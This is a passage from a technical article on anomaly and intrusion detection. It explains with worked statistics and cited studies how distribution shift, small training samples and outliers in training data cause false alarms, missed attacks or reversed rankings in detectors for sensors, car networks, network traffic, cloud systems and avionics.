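| Mean rises | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 5.8% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Mean falls | −1, 1 | 2, 1 | 5.8% | 28% | 0.75 |
| Spread grows | 0, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 | 8.6% | 61% | 0.86 |
| Mean rises, attack lowers readings | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 66% | 6% | 0.08 |

The most obvious failure is a rise in false alarms. For a sensor that takes one reading a minute, the detector raises about 14 false alarms a day at the nominal rate. This rises to about 83 if the mean moves by one standard deviation, or to about 124 if instead the spread grows to 1.5 times its original value.

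Missed attacks are harder to notice. When the mean falls to −1, an attack that adds 3 takes the reading to 2, which is unremarkable compared with the training data, and the detection rate drops from 66% to 28%. Attacks can also go undetected when the system becomes steadier. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5, false alarms almost stop. An attack that adds 2 is then four standard deviations from normal, but the detector catches only 12% of such attacks because its threshold was set using noisier data.

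In the last row the ranking is reversed, and most attacks get lower anomaly scores than most normal readings. The AUROC is the probability that a random attack reading A scores higher than a random normal reading N. This happens when |A| > |N|, which is the same as A − N and A + N having the same sign. These two quantities are independent, with means −2 and 4 and a variance of 2 each. The probability that both are positive is 0.079 × 0.998, and the probability that both are negative is 0.921 × 0.002, so the AUROC is about 0.08.

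### Why a new threshold cannot undo a reversal

Because the ranking is reversed, every threshold does worse than chance. Raising the threshold to 5.33 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the detector then catches fewer than one attack in 100,000. Lowering it to 0.7 catches 66% of the attacks but flags 99% of the normal readings. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, and here the attacks mostly score below the normal readings. On real data, a few thresholds may still beat chance even when the AUROC is below 0.5, because the AUROC is an average over thresholds.

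When anomalies still mostly score above normal data, a new threshold can help a great deal. For the steadier sensor, a threshold of 1.29 brings the false-positive rate back to 1% and raises the detection rate from 12% to 92%. The AUROC does not reveal the problem, because it stays above 0.99 throughout. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) explains that two sets of scores can have very different distributions and the same AUROC, so the best threshold for one may be wrong for the other. *RankShift* (2026) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.983 on Thunderbird, a collection of supercomputer logs, but caught only 21% of the anomalies at a threshold intended to give a 5% false-positive rate. The threshold was probably stricter than intended, because a detector that catches 21% of anomalies at an actual false-positive rate of 5% can have an AUROC of at most about 0.96.

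Measurements on photographs show both kinds of loss. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) found in *Anomaly Detection Under Distribution Shift* that existing image detectors were ineffective under new lighting, poses or backgrounds. Efe and Temizel (2026) examined how much of such a loss separate thresholds could recover in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. They used pictures of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, and randomly left each test picture unchanged, darkened it or shrank it within its frame. They computed the AUROC for each condition separately and for all conditions together.

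The AUROC of one detector, CSAD, fell from 0.977 to 0.681. About three quarters of that loss occurred even when all the pictures shared one condition, so a separate threshold for each condition could not recover it. The AUROC of another detector, SALAD, fell from 0.964 to 0.623, but about two thirds of its loss appeared only when pictures from different conditions were ranked together. Separate thresholds would help with that part of the loss if the operator knew each picture's condition. Both alterations were digital, and real low light would also add noise and uneven illumination.

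A new reference changes the score, so it can correct problems that a new threshold cannot. If the sensor's operator learns that normal readings now centre on 3 and replaces |x| with |x − 3|, the false-positive rate returns to 1%. The detection rate for the attack that pulls readings back to 1 is then 28%, and the AUROC is 0.86. An attack that moved the reading by 2 before the shift would have given the same figures, so the shift itself destroyed no information.

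In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if a shift applies the same reversible change to every observation, the best achievable detection rate at any false-positive rate stays the same. But variation that differs from one observation to the next can destroy information. In the sensor example, when the standard deviation grows to 1.5, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92 even for a score designed for an attack that adds 3.

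They also measured how much of the loss in practice comes from an outdated reference. They tested nearest-neighbour detectors built on four image networks under changed imaging conditions and kept the 40 cases in which the AUROC fell by at least 0.05. The average loss was between 0.20 and 0.45, depending on the network. Rebuilding the reference from 16 normal pictures of the new condition recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss, and at least half in all but one case. The features these detectors used could therefore still distinguish defects from normal products, and the loss came mostly from comparing new pictures with old normal ones.

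Xu and colleagues found a smaller effect in networks of people and messages. Their detector re-estimates the mean and covariance of normal links at each time step. On messages between students, with 1% artificial anomalies, leaving out this correction lowered the AUROC from 0.966 to 0.917.

Raising the alarm on low scores instead of high ones can correct a reversed ranking, but choosing the direction requires knowing what the attacks look like. Flipping the scores in this way gives an AUROC of 0.92 for the attack in the last row of the table. The detector would then miss an attack that pushes the reading from 3 up to 6. *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* (2026) therefore uses flipped scores only to check that an AUROC below 0.5 reflects a real reversal.

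Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, show that the better direction can differ from one anomaly to the next. They treated each class of a labelled image dataset in turn as the anomaly and trained three kinds of detector on the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43% of cases when the detectors used raw pixels, compared with 3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Normal behaviour did not change between training and test. The reversals arose because some held-out classes lay in the middle of the varied normal data, closer to the centre than many normal pictures. An AUROC below 0.5 alone therefore does not show that a normality shift has occurred.

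### Ten years of network traffic

The best-known example of reversal over time comes from Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*. They used Kyoto-2006+, a record of traffic to 348 honeypots (decoy computers meant to attract attackers) at Kyoto University between November 2006 and December 2015. They trained 11 detectors on data from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on other data from the same years, on data from 2011 to 2013, and on data from 2014 to 2015.

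The table gives the AUROC of three of them. An isolation forest splits the data at random values and gives a high score to observations that it can isolate in few splits. Deep SVDD transforms the data with a neural network and then fits the spherical one-class boundary.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
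| Autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

On data from the last two years, seven of the 11 detectors had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.35, and the other four were close to chance. The decline was sometimes sudden. A detector based on the language model BERT scored 0.85 on the training years, 0.86 on the next three and 0.28 on the last two.

Dragoi and colleagues compared traffic from different years by measuring how far one dataset would have to move to match another. Normal traffic from 2014 and 2015 was far from the normal traffic of the training years, while attacks from those two years were close to it. The last row of the sensor table shows the same arrangement.

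They suggest that one cause may be traffic of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into addresses. Its share rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. This is a change in the proportion of a known activity, and it is probably too small to explain the reversal alone. Even if every DNS connection scored higher than every attack, the isolation forest's AUROC would fall from 0.75 to about 0.49, because the other 63% of normal traffic would rank as before. This assumes that the percentages apply to normal traffic and that nothing else changed. Han and colleagues report a larger change in the same dataset, where the share of connections using UDP, the protocol that usually carries DNS requests, rose from about 1% in 2006 to 2010 to over 85% in 2014 and 2015. A rise of that size could reverse the ranking in the worst case, even if the attacks had stayed the same.

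The setting was also unusual. Honeypots do not request connections, so nearly everything that reaches them is unsolicited, and 89.5% of the records are anomalies. The small amount of normal traffic may be quite unlike that of an office or a university department. Dragoi and colleagues also chose the dataset because it drifts, having found no clear shift over time in the system logs they examined first. Their results show how badly detectors can fail when both normal traffic and attacks change, but give little evidence of how often this happens.

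### New software in the cloud

*CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied changes with known causes. The researchers recorded system calls (requests that programs make to the core of the operating system) on a cloud system run by Kubernetes, which manages applications in isolated containers. An application shift replaces one web application with another, a version shift replaces one release with another, and a cloud architecture shift replaces the runtime, the software that starts and manages the containers.

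The dataset has 27,000 normal traces and 20 attack scenarios (the number of attack traces is reported as both 2,000 and 2,500). Scripts generated the normal traces by following links, posting comments and logging in. Yu and colleagues trained eight detectors on WordPress 6.2 with one combination of runtimes, then tested them on that set-up and six altered ones.

The table shows two of the detectors. DeepLog predicts the next log entry and flags entries to which it gave a low probability. The variational autoencoder represents each input as a distribution of codes instead of a single code. "Correct alarms" is the share of alarms caused by attacks.

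| Test condition | DeepLog: attacks detected | DeepLog: correct alarms | Autoencoder: attacks detected | Autoencoder: correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 93% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Jinja application | 92% | 70% | 100% | 88% |
| Joomla application | 90% | 61% | 100% | 87% |
| WordPress 4.8 | 92% | 59% | 100% | 89% |
| WordPress 5.6 | 91% | 83% | 100% | 72% |
| gVisor runtime | 92% | 57% | 100% | 50% |
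| CRI-O runtime | 95% | 52% | 100% | 52% |

When normal behaviour changes, the detectors still catch attacks but raise more false alarms. With the new runtimes, CHIDS, a variational autoencoder and the weakest of the eight detectors, flagged every attack, but only half of its alarms were correct and its AUROC was about 0.5. A detector that flags everything would produce these figures if half of the test traces were attacks. If that was the proportion, CHIDS was also flagging nearly all normal traces.

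The recordings suggest that the runtime mattered so much because changing it made harmless activity look more unusual than an attack had looked before the change. A new runtime altered the share of the most affected system call by more than 30 percentage points, while the largest difference between attacks and normal use was 4.67 points. Changing the application or the version altered the share by a little over 3 points. The runtimes had a large effect because gVisor wraps system calls for security and CRI-O makes many calls of its own. Combining a new runtime with another application or version lowered the variational autoencoder's AUROC further, to between 0.64 and 0.68, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for a new runtime alone.

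None of the eight detectors showed a clear reversal. A likely reason is that the attacks came from the same 20 scenarios throughout, whereas in the Kyoto data the attacks changed along with the normal traffic. Yu and colleagues tried various settings and reported the best result for each condition. An operator who had to keep one setting through an upgrade could get worse results. Real users also behave less predictably than scripts.

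### Whether a change in inputs alone does harm

Han and colleagues use the term "virtual shift" for a change in P(x), the distribution of observations, that leaves P(y|x), the probability that a given observation x is normal or anomalous, unchanged. They state that a virtual shift does not reduce a model's performance.

The worked example contradicts this. If nobody attacks the sensor, every reading is normal before and after the mean moves from 0 to 1. P(y|x) therefore stays the same and only P(x) changes, yet the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5.8%. The same holds for the car that spends more time on the motorway. Its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, although the car does nothing new.

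The claim would be true of a detector that classified every possible observation correctly, because its accuracy would not depend on which observations arrived. A distance-from-normal detector flags unusual but harmless observations by design, so it makes more errors when those observations become common.

A moved mean would change P(y|x) if "anomalous" were defined as "rare at the time", because a reading of 3 would be anomalous while the mean is 0 and normal once the mean reaches 3. But under that definition few changes in P(x) would be harmless, so distinguishing them from changes in P(y|x) would be much less useful. The method used by Han and colleagues does not depend on this distinction, because it detects shifts by comparing distributions of the detector's outputs, which either kind of change can alter.

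Han and colleagues' trial at a Chinese electricity company includes a case in which almost only the inputs changed. They trained a log detector for each of several devices and counted the false alarms in weeks 1, 9 and 18. On a business platform, the count rose from 45 to 1,027 and then to 1,678. They traced the rise to large changes in the number of users and in the use of a file-transfer service. Part of the rise may come from a larger number of log entries, because they report counts rather than rates.

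On another device, a system update changed the order in which services ran after a restart, which altered the relations between events. False alarms rose from 68 to 3,071 and then stayed about level, at 3,103. On a device with no detected shift, they rose from 14 to 25 and then to 79. The company had no record of which events were true anomalies, so the trial could not show whether the detectors were also missing attacks.

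## Sampling error when conditions stay the same

A detector can raise false alarms and miss attacks even when normal behaviour has not changed, because it estimates normal behaviour from a limited number of readings and the estimate may be poor.

### The Mahalanobis distance of a new normal reading

For Gaussian data, an exact formula gives the effect of this error on the squared Mahalanobis distance. Suppose n ambient readings and one new normal reading x are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, with p features and covariance matrix C. The operator computes the mean μ̂ and covariance matrix Ĉ from the ambient readings.

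Both estimates add error. The estimated mean has a covariance of C/n, so the difference x − μ̂ has a covariance of (1 + 1/n)C. The matrix Ĉ also varies from sample to sample, independently of that difference. If this second error were the only one, the squared distance would be p(n − 1)/(n − p) times an F variable, by Hotelling's theorem, for which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a proof. Multiplying by 1 + 1/n gives

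s(x) ~ [p(n² − 1) / (n(n − p))] × F(p, n − p).

An F variable with p and n − p degrees of freedom is the ratio of two independent averages of squared standard normal variables, with p terms in the numerator and n − p in the denominator. The formula requires more readings than features. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) uses the same distribution to test new readings from industrial processes.

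If the mean and covariance were known exactly, the squared distance with 50 features would average 50, and 1% of normal readings would exceed the textbook threshold of 76.15. When both are estimated from 100 readings, the squared distance is 99.99 times an F variable and averages 104.2, so 83% of normal readings exceed that threshold and raise an alarm.

The table repeats the calculation for larger samples. The last column gives the detection rate for an attack that shifts the readings by a true squared distance of 50, for example by moving one independent feature about seven standard deviations. All rates are averages over the possible sets of ambient readings.

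| Readings | Average distance | False-positive rate at 76.15 | Threshold for a 1% rate | Attacks detected at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104.2 | 83% | 195 | 54% |
| 250 | 63.1 | 17% | 102 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 52.7 | 2.5% | 81 | 91% |
| Exact mean and covariance | 50 | 1% | 76.15 | 92% |

These figures assume independent readings. Consecutive messages from a car are nearly identical, so a recording of 100,000 messages may contain far less information than 100,000 independent readings would.

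### What a held-out threshold can repair

An operator can correct the false-positive rate without the formula by setting the threshold from ambient readings kept out of the fit. Their scores are inflated for the same reason as those of new normal readings. With 100 reference readings, the 99th percentile of the held-out scores would be near 195, apart from the threshold's sampling error, and about 1% of new normal readings would exceed it.

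The detector would still miss nearly half of the attacks in the example, compared with 8% if the mean and covariance were exact. This is because the score divides by estimated variances, some of which are far from the true ones. If all 50 true variances are 1, random-matrix theory predicts that the variances estimated from 100 readings will range from roughly 0.09 to 2.9. The score therefore exaggerates harmless deviations more than elevenfold in some directions and shrinks real anomalies to about a third in others. Changing the threshold cannot correct these weights, because the threshold is a single number applied to the total.

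Radar engineers treat the two effects separately. *Impact of covariance mismatched training samples on constant false alarm rate detectors* (2020) describes detectors whose threshold can guarantee a given false-alarm rate whatever the true covariance, as long as the training samples share it. A separate "loss factor" measures the signal strength lost by estimating the covariance.

Setting the threshold from the reference readings' own squared distances would be much worse. With 50 features and 100 readings, those distances average 49.5 and none can exceed 98, which is less than the average for a new normal reading. Their 99th percentile is about 65, and 93% of new normal readings would exceed it. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* therefore gives separate alarm limits for readings used in the fit and for later ones.

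### Fewer features and shrinkage

Removing features reduces the number of quantities to estimate. Suppose the operator keeps only ten of the 50 features, including the one that the attack moves by seven standard deviations. With 100 readings, the textbook threshold for ten features flags about 3% of normal readings. A threshold corrected to flag 1% of normal readings catches more than 99% of the attacks. If the attacked feature is among the 40 discarded and is independent of the rest, the detector flags only 1% of the attacks, the same share as for normal readings.

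Shrinkage keeps all the features but replaces Ĉ with a compromise:

Ĉ_shrunk = (1 − α)Ĉ + α(tr(Ĉ)/p)I,

where I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. This pulls every estimated variance towards their average. In the example with 100 readings, setting α to 0.1 raises the smallest estimated variance from about 0.09 to 0.18 and so halves the largest exaggeration. It also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer readings than features. The drawback is that some directions really do vary little, and shrinkage makes the detector less sensitive to small departures there. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses it for the high-dimensional features of an image detector.

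Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect on chatbots, which have to recognise requests outside their subject. They trained a language model on five examples of each kind of request and used its 768 internal features. With the same model and features, the AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance matrix from 60 examples and 0.99 when they used about 30,000. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, fewer than the number of features. At a threshold that caught 95% of requests outside the chatbot's subject, the share of ordinary requests flagged fell from 38% to 4%.

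In another test with five examples of each kind, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. Setting all the correlations to zero and keeping only the variances did almost as well. On another dataset, with 1,500 examples, shrinkage made no difference and dropping the correlations made the results slightly worse. Ignoring correlations therefore helps when there are too few examples to estimate them, but the detector then misses any change in them.

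### Nearest neighbours and autoencoders

Sparse sampling also inflates nearest-neighbour scores, even though they don't require estimating a covariance matrix. Suppose the share of normal readings within a distance r of a point grows as r^b, where b is the number of directions in which the data actually vary. With n training readings, the distance to the k-th neighbour is then roughly proportional to (k/n)^(1/b). If b = 10 and k is fixed, halving that distance takes about 1,000 times as many readings. An attack that moves a reading by less than the usual distance between neighbours is hard to detect.

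Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, prove a bound on the sampling error of these distances. If k is a fixed share of the readings, the largest error over all possible observations is, with high probability, at most of order √(d log n / n), where d is the number of features. The bound assumes independent readings and a regular distribution, and it contains an unknown constant, so an operator cannot use it to calculate how many readings are enough.

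Sampling error affects rare activities most. Suppose a car spends 1% of its time reversing, and the detector scores each reading by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data. A training sample of 300 independent readings has an 82% chance of containing fewer than five from reversing, compared with 3% for a sample of 1,000. When there are fewer than five, the fifth neighbour of a new reversing reading must come from another activity, so the new reading gets a high anomaly score.

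An autoencoder minimises its average error over the reference data, so an activity with few readings has little influence on what it learns. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures. If the network has too little capacity, it may keep the patterns that all activities share and lose those specific to one, which causes false alarms. If it has too much, it may also reconstruct combinations of normal patterns that never occur together, which hides anomalies.

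Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found both kinds of error in one network trained on handwritten digits. The network accurately reconstructed an image that shared features with several digits but resembled none of them, and it reconstructed nearby normal images badly. More data would not necessarily fix this, because training on normal data does not limit how well the network reconstructs anything else.

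### Odd readings in the ambient data

A few extreme readings can distort the estimates even in a large sample. Blevins, Moriano and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark*, which used the ROAD recordings of a single car. They looked for injected messages by measuring the time between successive messages with the same ID, and trained only on the dynamometer captures to match the conditions of the attacks.

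For one ID, removing outliers reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between messages from 0.352 seconds to 0.001 seconds, and the longest gap from 179.8 seconds to 0.019 seconds. The outliers had made a Gaussian model of the gaps useless for detecting injected messages, which shorten the gaps. Even a gap of zero is less than 0.02 seconds below the mean, which is under a tenth of the inflated standard deviation.

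Blevins and colleagues identified the outliers with the Minimum Covariance Determinant, a robust way to estimate a mean and covariance. It looks for the most tightly clustered subset of a fixed size, at least half of the readings, as measured by the determinant of the subset's covariance matrix. It then estimates the mean and covariance from that subset and rescales the covariance because the subset leaves out the tails.

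For a single variable, the method sorts the readings and picks the h consecutive values with the smallest variance. For example, gaps of 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 500 milliseconds have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 200, so the longest gap is only about two standard deviations from the mean. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, call this effect masking, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. With h = 4, the method picks 9, 10, 10 and 11, which have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.8 before rescaling. The gap of 500 is then obvious.

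The robust fit has more sampling error than an ordinary fit. For Gaussian data with two features, Hubert and colleagues report that variances estimated from the tightest half of the readings are 6% as efficient as ordinary estimates, so matching the precision of ordinary estimates takes about 17 times as many readings. A second step, which adds back the readings close to the robust fit, raises the efficiency to 45.5%. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five readings per feature.

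Blevins and colleagues set the expected share of outliers at 0.01% and compared four detectors with and without these readings in the training data. The Mean detector raises an alarm if at least three of the last six gaps between messages are shorter than a set fraction of the average gap. Binning raises an alarm if the last six messages arrived within a set multiple of the average gap. The Gaussian detector fits a normal distribution to the gaps and raises an alarm after three improbable gaps in a row. The kernel density detector does the same with a smoothed histogram. The table shows the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against detection rate. Attacks made up 3.9% of the test messages, so random alarms would score about 3.9%.

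| Detector | Outliers kept in training | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | 87.6% | 82.2% |
| Mean | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Kernel density | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Gaussian | 0.0% | 9.0% |

Removing the outliers kept the two distribution-based detectors from failing completely, but they still performed poorly. It hardly affected the Mean detector, because a few long gaps among very many barely change an average. The Binning detector got worse, and Blevins and colleagues do not explain why. At their best thresholds, Mean and Binning reached F1 scores of about 99% with or without the outliers.

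Blevins and colleagues conclude that the tails of a fitted distribution work poorly for detecting these attacks. But the alarm rules may explain part of the difference in performance. In most of the attacks, each false message came just after a true one, so very short gaps between messages alternated with nearly normal ones. A rule that needs three abnormal gaps among the last six suits this pattern better than one that needs three in a row. The two weak detectors also did best at the most lenient threshold tried, so an even more lenient one might have improved their results.

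Their estimate of 1,821 alerts per minute for Binning overstates the number of false alarms because it applies 1.4%, the share of alarms that were false, to all messages. The published precision and detection rate imply about 70 false alarms per minute, which is still far too many for a driver.

### An error, an attack or a rare normal event

An ID that normally appears more than 50 times a second did not appear for three minutes in the ambient data. Blevins and colleagues attribute such gaps to messages sent at irregular times. A recording fault could produce the same gap, and in recordings less carefully controlled than theirs, so could an attacker who had stopped the unit from transmitting. The right way to treat the gap depends on its cause, which cannot be determined from the gap's length alone.

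Errors should be removed from the training data because they widen the model of normal behaviour for no benefit. Attacks should also be removed, because the detector would otherwise learn to accept them. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector that stores an attack reading gives a low score to the next similar attack. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how outlying training points can stretch the covariance used in the Mahalanobis distance towards some anomalies and so reduce their scores. Rare normal events should be kept, because deleting one causes a false alarm whenever it recurs.

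In *TailedCore*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of filtering outliers out of the training data, using photographs of 15 industrial products. Six common products had their full set of training pictures, some showing defects, and nine rare products had only four pictures each, all of intact items. PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector that does not filter out outliers, had an AUROC of 0.92 on the rare products and 0.71 on the common ones. SoftPatch, which first discards the most unusual 15% of image patches, had 0.68 on the rare products and 0.98 on the common ones. The filter had removed most of the rare products' patches along with the defects.

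Their own detector reached about 0.95 on both groups by estimating how many pictures show each product and returning pictures of rare products to the training data. This method assumes that those pictures contain no defects. If it were used to detect attacks, it could therefore return an attack recorded only a few times to the training data as rare normal behaviour.

Automatic cleaning usually assumes the opposite. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) treats anomalies in the training data as harmful noise. Its method tracks how an autoencoder's reconstruction of each reading changes over the first ten rounds of training, then removes readings whose reconstructions change in unusual ways. This improved the F1 score of detectors trained on the cleaned data by 11.2% on average and kept at least 90% of the normal readings. But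 the method also removes readings from uncontaminated data, and any normal readings it removes are likely to be the unusual ones that a detector most needs in its training data.

Many other methods need to know how much of the data is contaminated, but this is typically unknown, as Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) point out in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*. Some methods fix a share in advance. For example, *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) drops the highest-scoring fifth of each training batch. Patra and Ben Taieb leave the training data unchanged and adjust the trained detector's scores using evidence from another source, such as a second detector or expert knowledge.

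In industrial quality control, the usual advice is to investigate each odd reading before discarding it. *Multivariate Control Charts* works through an example with 20 samples of a product, two of which lie outside the alarm limit. Removing those two tightens the limit, and a third sample then falls outside it. Removing the third as well makes the determinant of the covariance matrix 38% smaller than at the start. The chapter justifies the new limit by assuming that the factory can prevent such samples in future. The operator of a car monitor cannot prevent a driver from doing harmless but unusual things, such as opening a door while the car is moving, as happens in the ROAD recordings.

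## Which conditions the ambient data must cover, and how to tell when there is enough

More readings reduce sampling error only for the conditions they come from. For example, an extra hour of motorway data improves the estimate of normal motorway driving but not of normal reversing. The number of independent conditions in the ambient data therefore matters more than the number of readings, and it is usually far smaller.

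### Readings and captures

The 12 attack-free captures in the ROAD dataset last about three hours. If a car's network carries 2,000 messages a second, three hours of traffic contain more than 20 million messages, but these are far from independent. The effective sample size is the number of independent readings that would estimate an average equally well. For n readings it is

n_eff = n / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ],

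where ρₖ is the correlation between readings k steps apart and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If the correlation shrinks by a constant factor r with each step, the result is roughly n(1 − r)/(1 + r). With r = 0.999, a recording of 100,000 readings is worth about 50 independent ones.

Even 50 may be too many, because some things, such as the driver and the weather, stay the same throughout a capture. The correlation they cause does not fade, however long the capture lasts. For c captures of m readings each, with no other source of correlation,

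n_eff = cm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between captures. With 12 captures and ρ = 0.5, ten readings per capture give an effective sample size of 22, and a million readings per capture give 24. No amount of extra recording within the same captures can raise it above c/ρ, whereas doubling the number of captures doubles it.

These formulas concern the precision of an average. The ambient data must also include each condition at least once, and for this purpose each capture counts as one observation. Suppose an operator lists the conditions that the ambient data cover, then makes 12 more captures and finds no new ones. If a share p of all captures brings a new condition, the chance of 12 without one is (1 − p)¹², which falls to 5% when p is 0.22. The operator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 22% of future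 captures will bring a new condition. If one of the 12 had brought a new condition, the limit would be 34%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 captures with no new condition, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

The calculation assumes that future captures are sampled the same way as past ones. The ROAD captures do not meet this assumption for ordinary driving, because the researchers planned them and made ten of the 12 on a dynamometer. The captures used to make the list cannot also serve as the test, because the first one always counts as new.

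### Estimating what the recordings have missed

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, works on the captures already made. The operator sorts them into types and counts the types that occur exactly once, N₁. The estimated unseen mass, which is the probability that the next capture will be of a type not yet recorded, is

N₁ / n,

where n is the number of captures. Suppose 12 captures consist of four in town, three on the motorway, two in car parks, and one each of towing, snow and reversing uphill. Three types occur once, so the estimate is 3/12, or 25%.

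The reason is that each of those three captures would have been of a new type if the other 11 had come first. A type with probability p occurs exactly once in n independent captures with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the expected probability that a new capture belongs to a type missing from n − 1 earlier ones.

The estimate depends on what the operator counts as an observation and how finely the operator divides observations into types. If every message counts as an observation, even the single drive in snow supplies thousands, so no type occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If every combination of driver, route and weather is its own type, all 12 captures are unique and the estimate is 100%. A useful division separates conditions that change the detector's scores.

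A training-time curve does not require the operator to define types. The operator trains the detector on growing amounts of ambient data, tests each version on later attack-free data, and plots the false-positive rate. When the curve levels off near the nominal rate, more data of the same kind will hardly help. If the training and test data come from one capture, however, the curve shows only how long the detector takes to learn that capture. It is better to add whole captures to the training data and test on others. Moriano and colleagues measured one point on such a curve when they trained on nine ROAD captures, tested on the remaining three, and found a false-positive rate of 13.64%.

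Both methods fail when recording stops before a rare or seasonal condition occurs. Suppose a monitor records one capture a day from May to September, 153 in all, in a place where it freezes on 60 days a year, all of them in winter. By September the false-alarm curve may be flat and the Good–Turing estimate zero. If the captures showed nothing new, the bound above would limit new conditions to 2% of future days, but it will freeze on 16% of days. Twelve days chosen at random from a whole year would have an 88% chance of including a freezing day, so for this purpose they are a better sample than the 153 consecutive days.

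### Early results from aircraft, cars and homes

Some systems are so regular that the curve falls almost at once. *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus* (Stan, Elovici and colleagues, 2017) studies a network that links the computers of military aircraft. One unit, the bus controller, starts every exchange, mostly in a fixed order and at fixed times. The detector learns how often each type of message follows another. It raises an alarm if a pair of successive messages is less probable than any pair in the training data.

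Researchers trained a detector on the beginning of an attack-free log from a real system, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. They had two such logs, lasting 68 and 83 seconds. On one log, false alarms reached zero after about three seconds of training. On the other, they came close to zero after about five seconds and fell further with about 17 more seconds of training. In the laboratory version of the network, the whole schedule repeated every 80 milliseconds or less, so three seconds would contain at least 37 repetitions.

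Each curve describes a single log, and Stan and colleagues recorded the two logs during different operations of the system. The first log contains 37 types of message and the second 43, so at least six types in the second never occur in the first. A detector trained only on the first log would treat those messages as anomalous, even though the curve for that log reached zero within three seconds.

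A detector for self-driving car software needed more varied driving data. In *Thread Homeostasis*, Alsharnouby and Somayaji (2019) built a detector that learns the usual short sequences of system calls and messages for each thread, a strand of a program that can run alongside others. They had 16 recordings of a demonstration car's sensors, each between 5 and 15 seconds long, and replayed them in a loop to the software that detects objects on the road. Hours of testing therefore produced many millions of calls from at most four minutes of driving.

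The researchers first trained the detector on three recordings, 28 seconds of driving in total, until an hour passed without a new sequence. When they replayed another recording for four hours, four of 40 threads triggered false alarms, and they concluded that three recordings were not enough. The false alarms came from the way several programs divided their work, not from an unfamiliar road. These programs used thread pools, in which any free thread takes the next task, and some threads had done little or no work during training. Even replaying a training recording could trigger false alarms, because the operating system might distribute the work differently.

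With seven training recordings, the detector raised no false alarms on the three core programs in six 12-hour tests. It still raised some on the graphics driver in two of the tests and on the USB disk driver in three. Alsharnouby and Somayaji had tested an earlier version of the detector that profiled whole programs instead of threads. They varied how long it had to go without seeing anything new before training ended. Lengthening this period from three minutes to three hours had no significant effect on false alarms, as expected if the extra time only repeats the same loop.

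The false-positive rates in that work are very low, such as one alarm in 187 million calls in one test of the graphics driver. But in preliminary runs of more than 24 hours, no new false alarms appeared after the first three hours, while the calls kept accumulating. Running the loop longer would therefore lower the rate. The number of recordings that raised an alarm is more informative.

Meidan, Avraham and colleagues (2023), in *CADeSH*, collected 21 days of traffic from identical Amazon streaming devices in several smart homes and in their laboratory. They trained on the home traffic and tested on traffic from the laboratory device, including attacks they launched on it. Training on all 172,832 traffic records gave the best results, but training on only the most recent 40,000, which covered about four days, gave nearly the same results.

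The smaller set was also the newer one, so this comparison does not show that 40,000 records are enough in general. Meidan and colleagues suggest that older records may have impaired the model, for instance because services had moved to new addresses. Random samples of 40,000 records from the whole period would have separated the effect of quantity from that of age. If the recent records came from all the training homes, the smaller set also kept much of the variety between users and networks. Four days also leave out holidays, which the researchers give as a cause of unusual but harmless traffic.

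### A bridge recorded for one winter

Bridges show the seasonal problem clearly. Engineers monitor the natural frequencies at which a bridge vibrates, because damage reduces stiffness. For a simple oscillator with stiffness K and mass M, the frequency is

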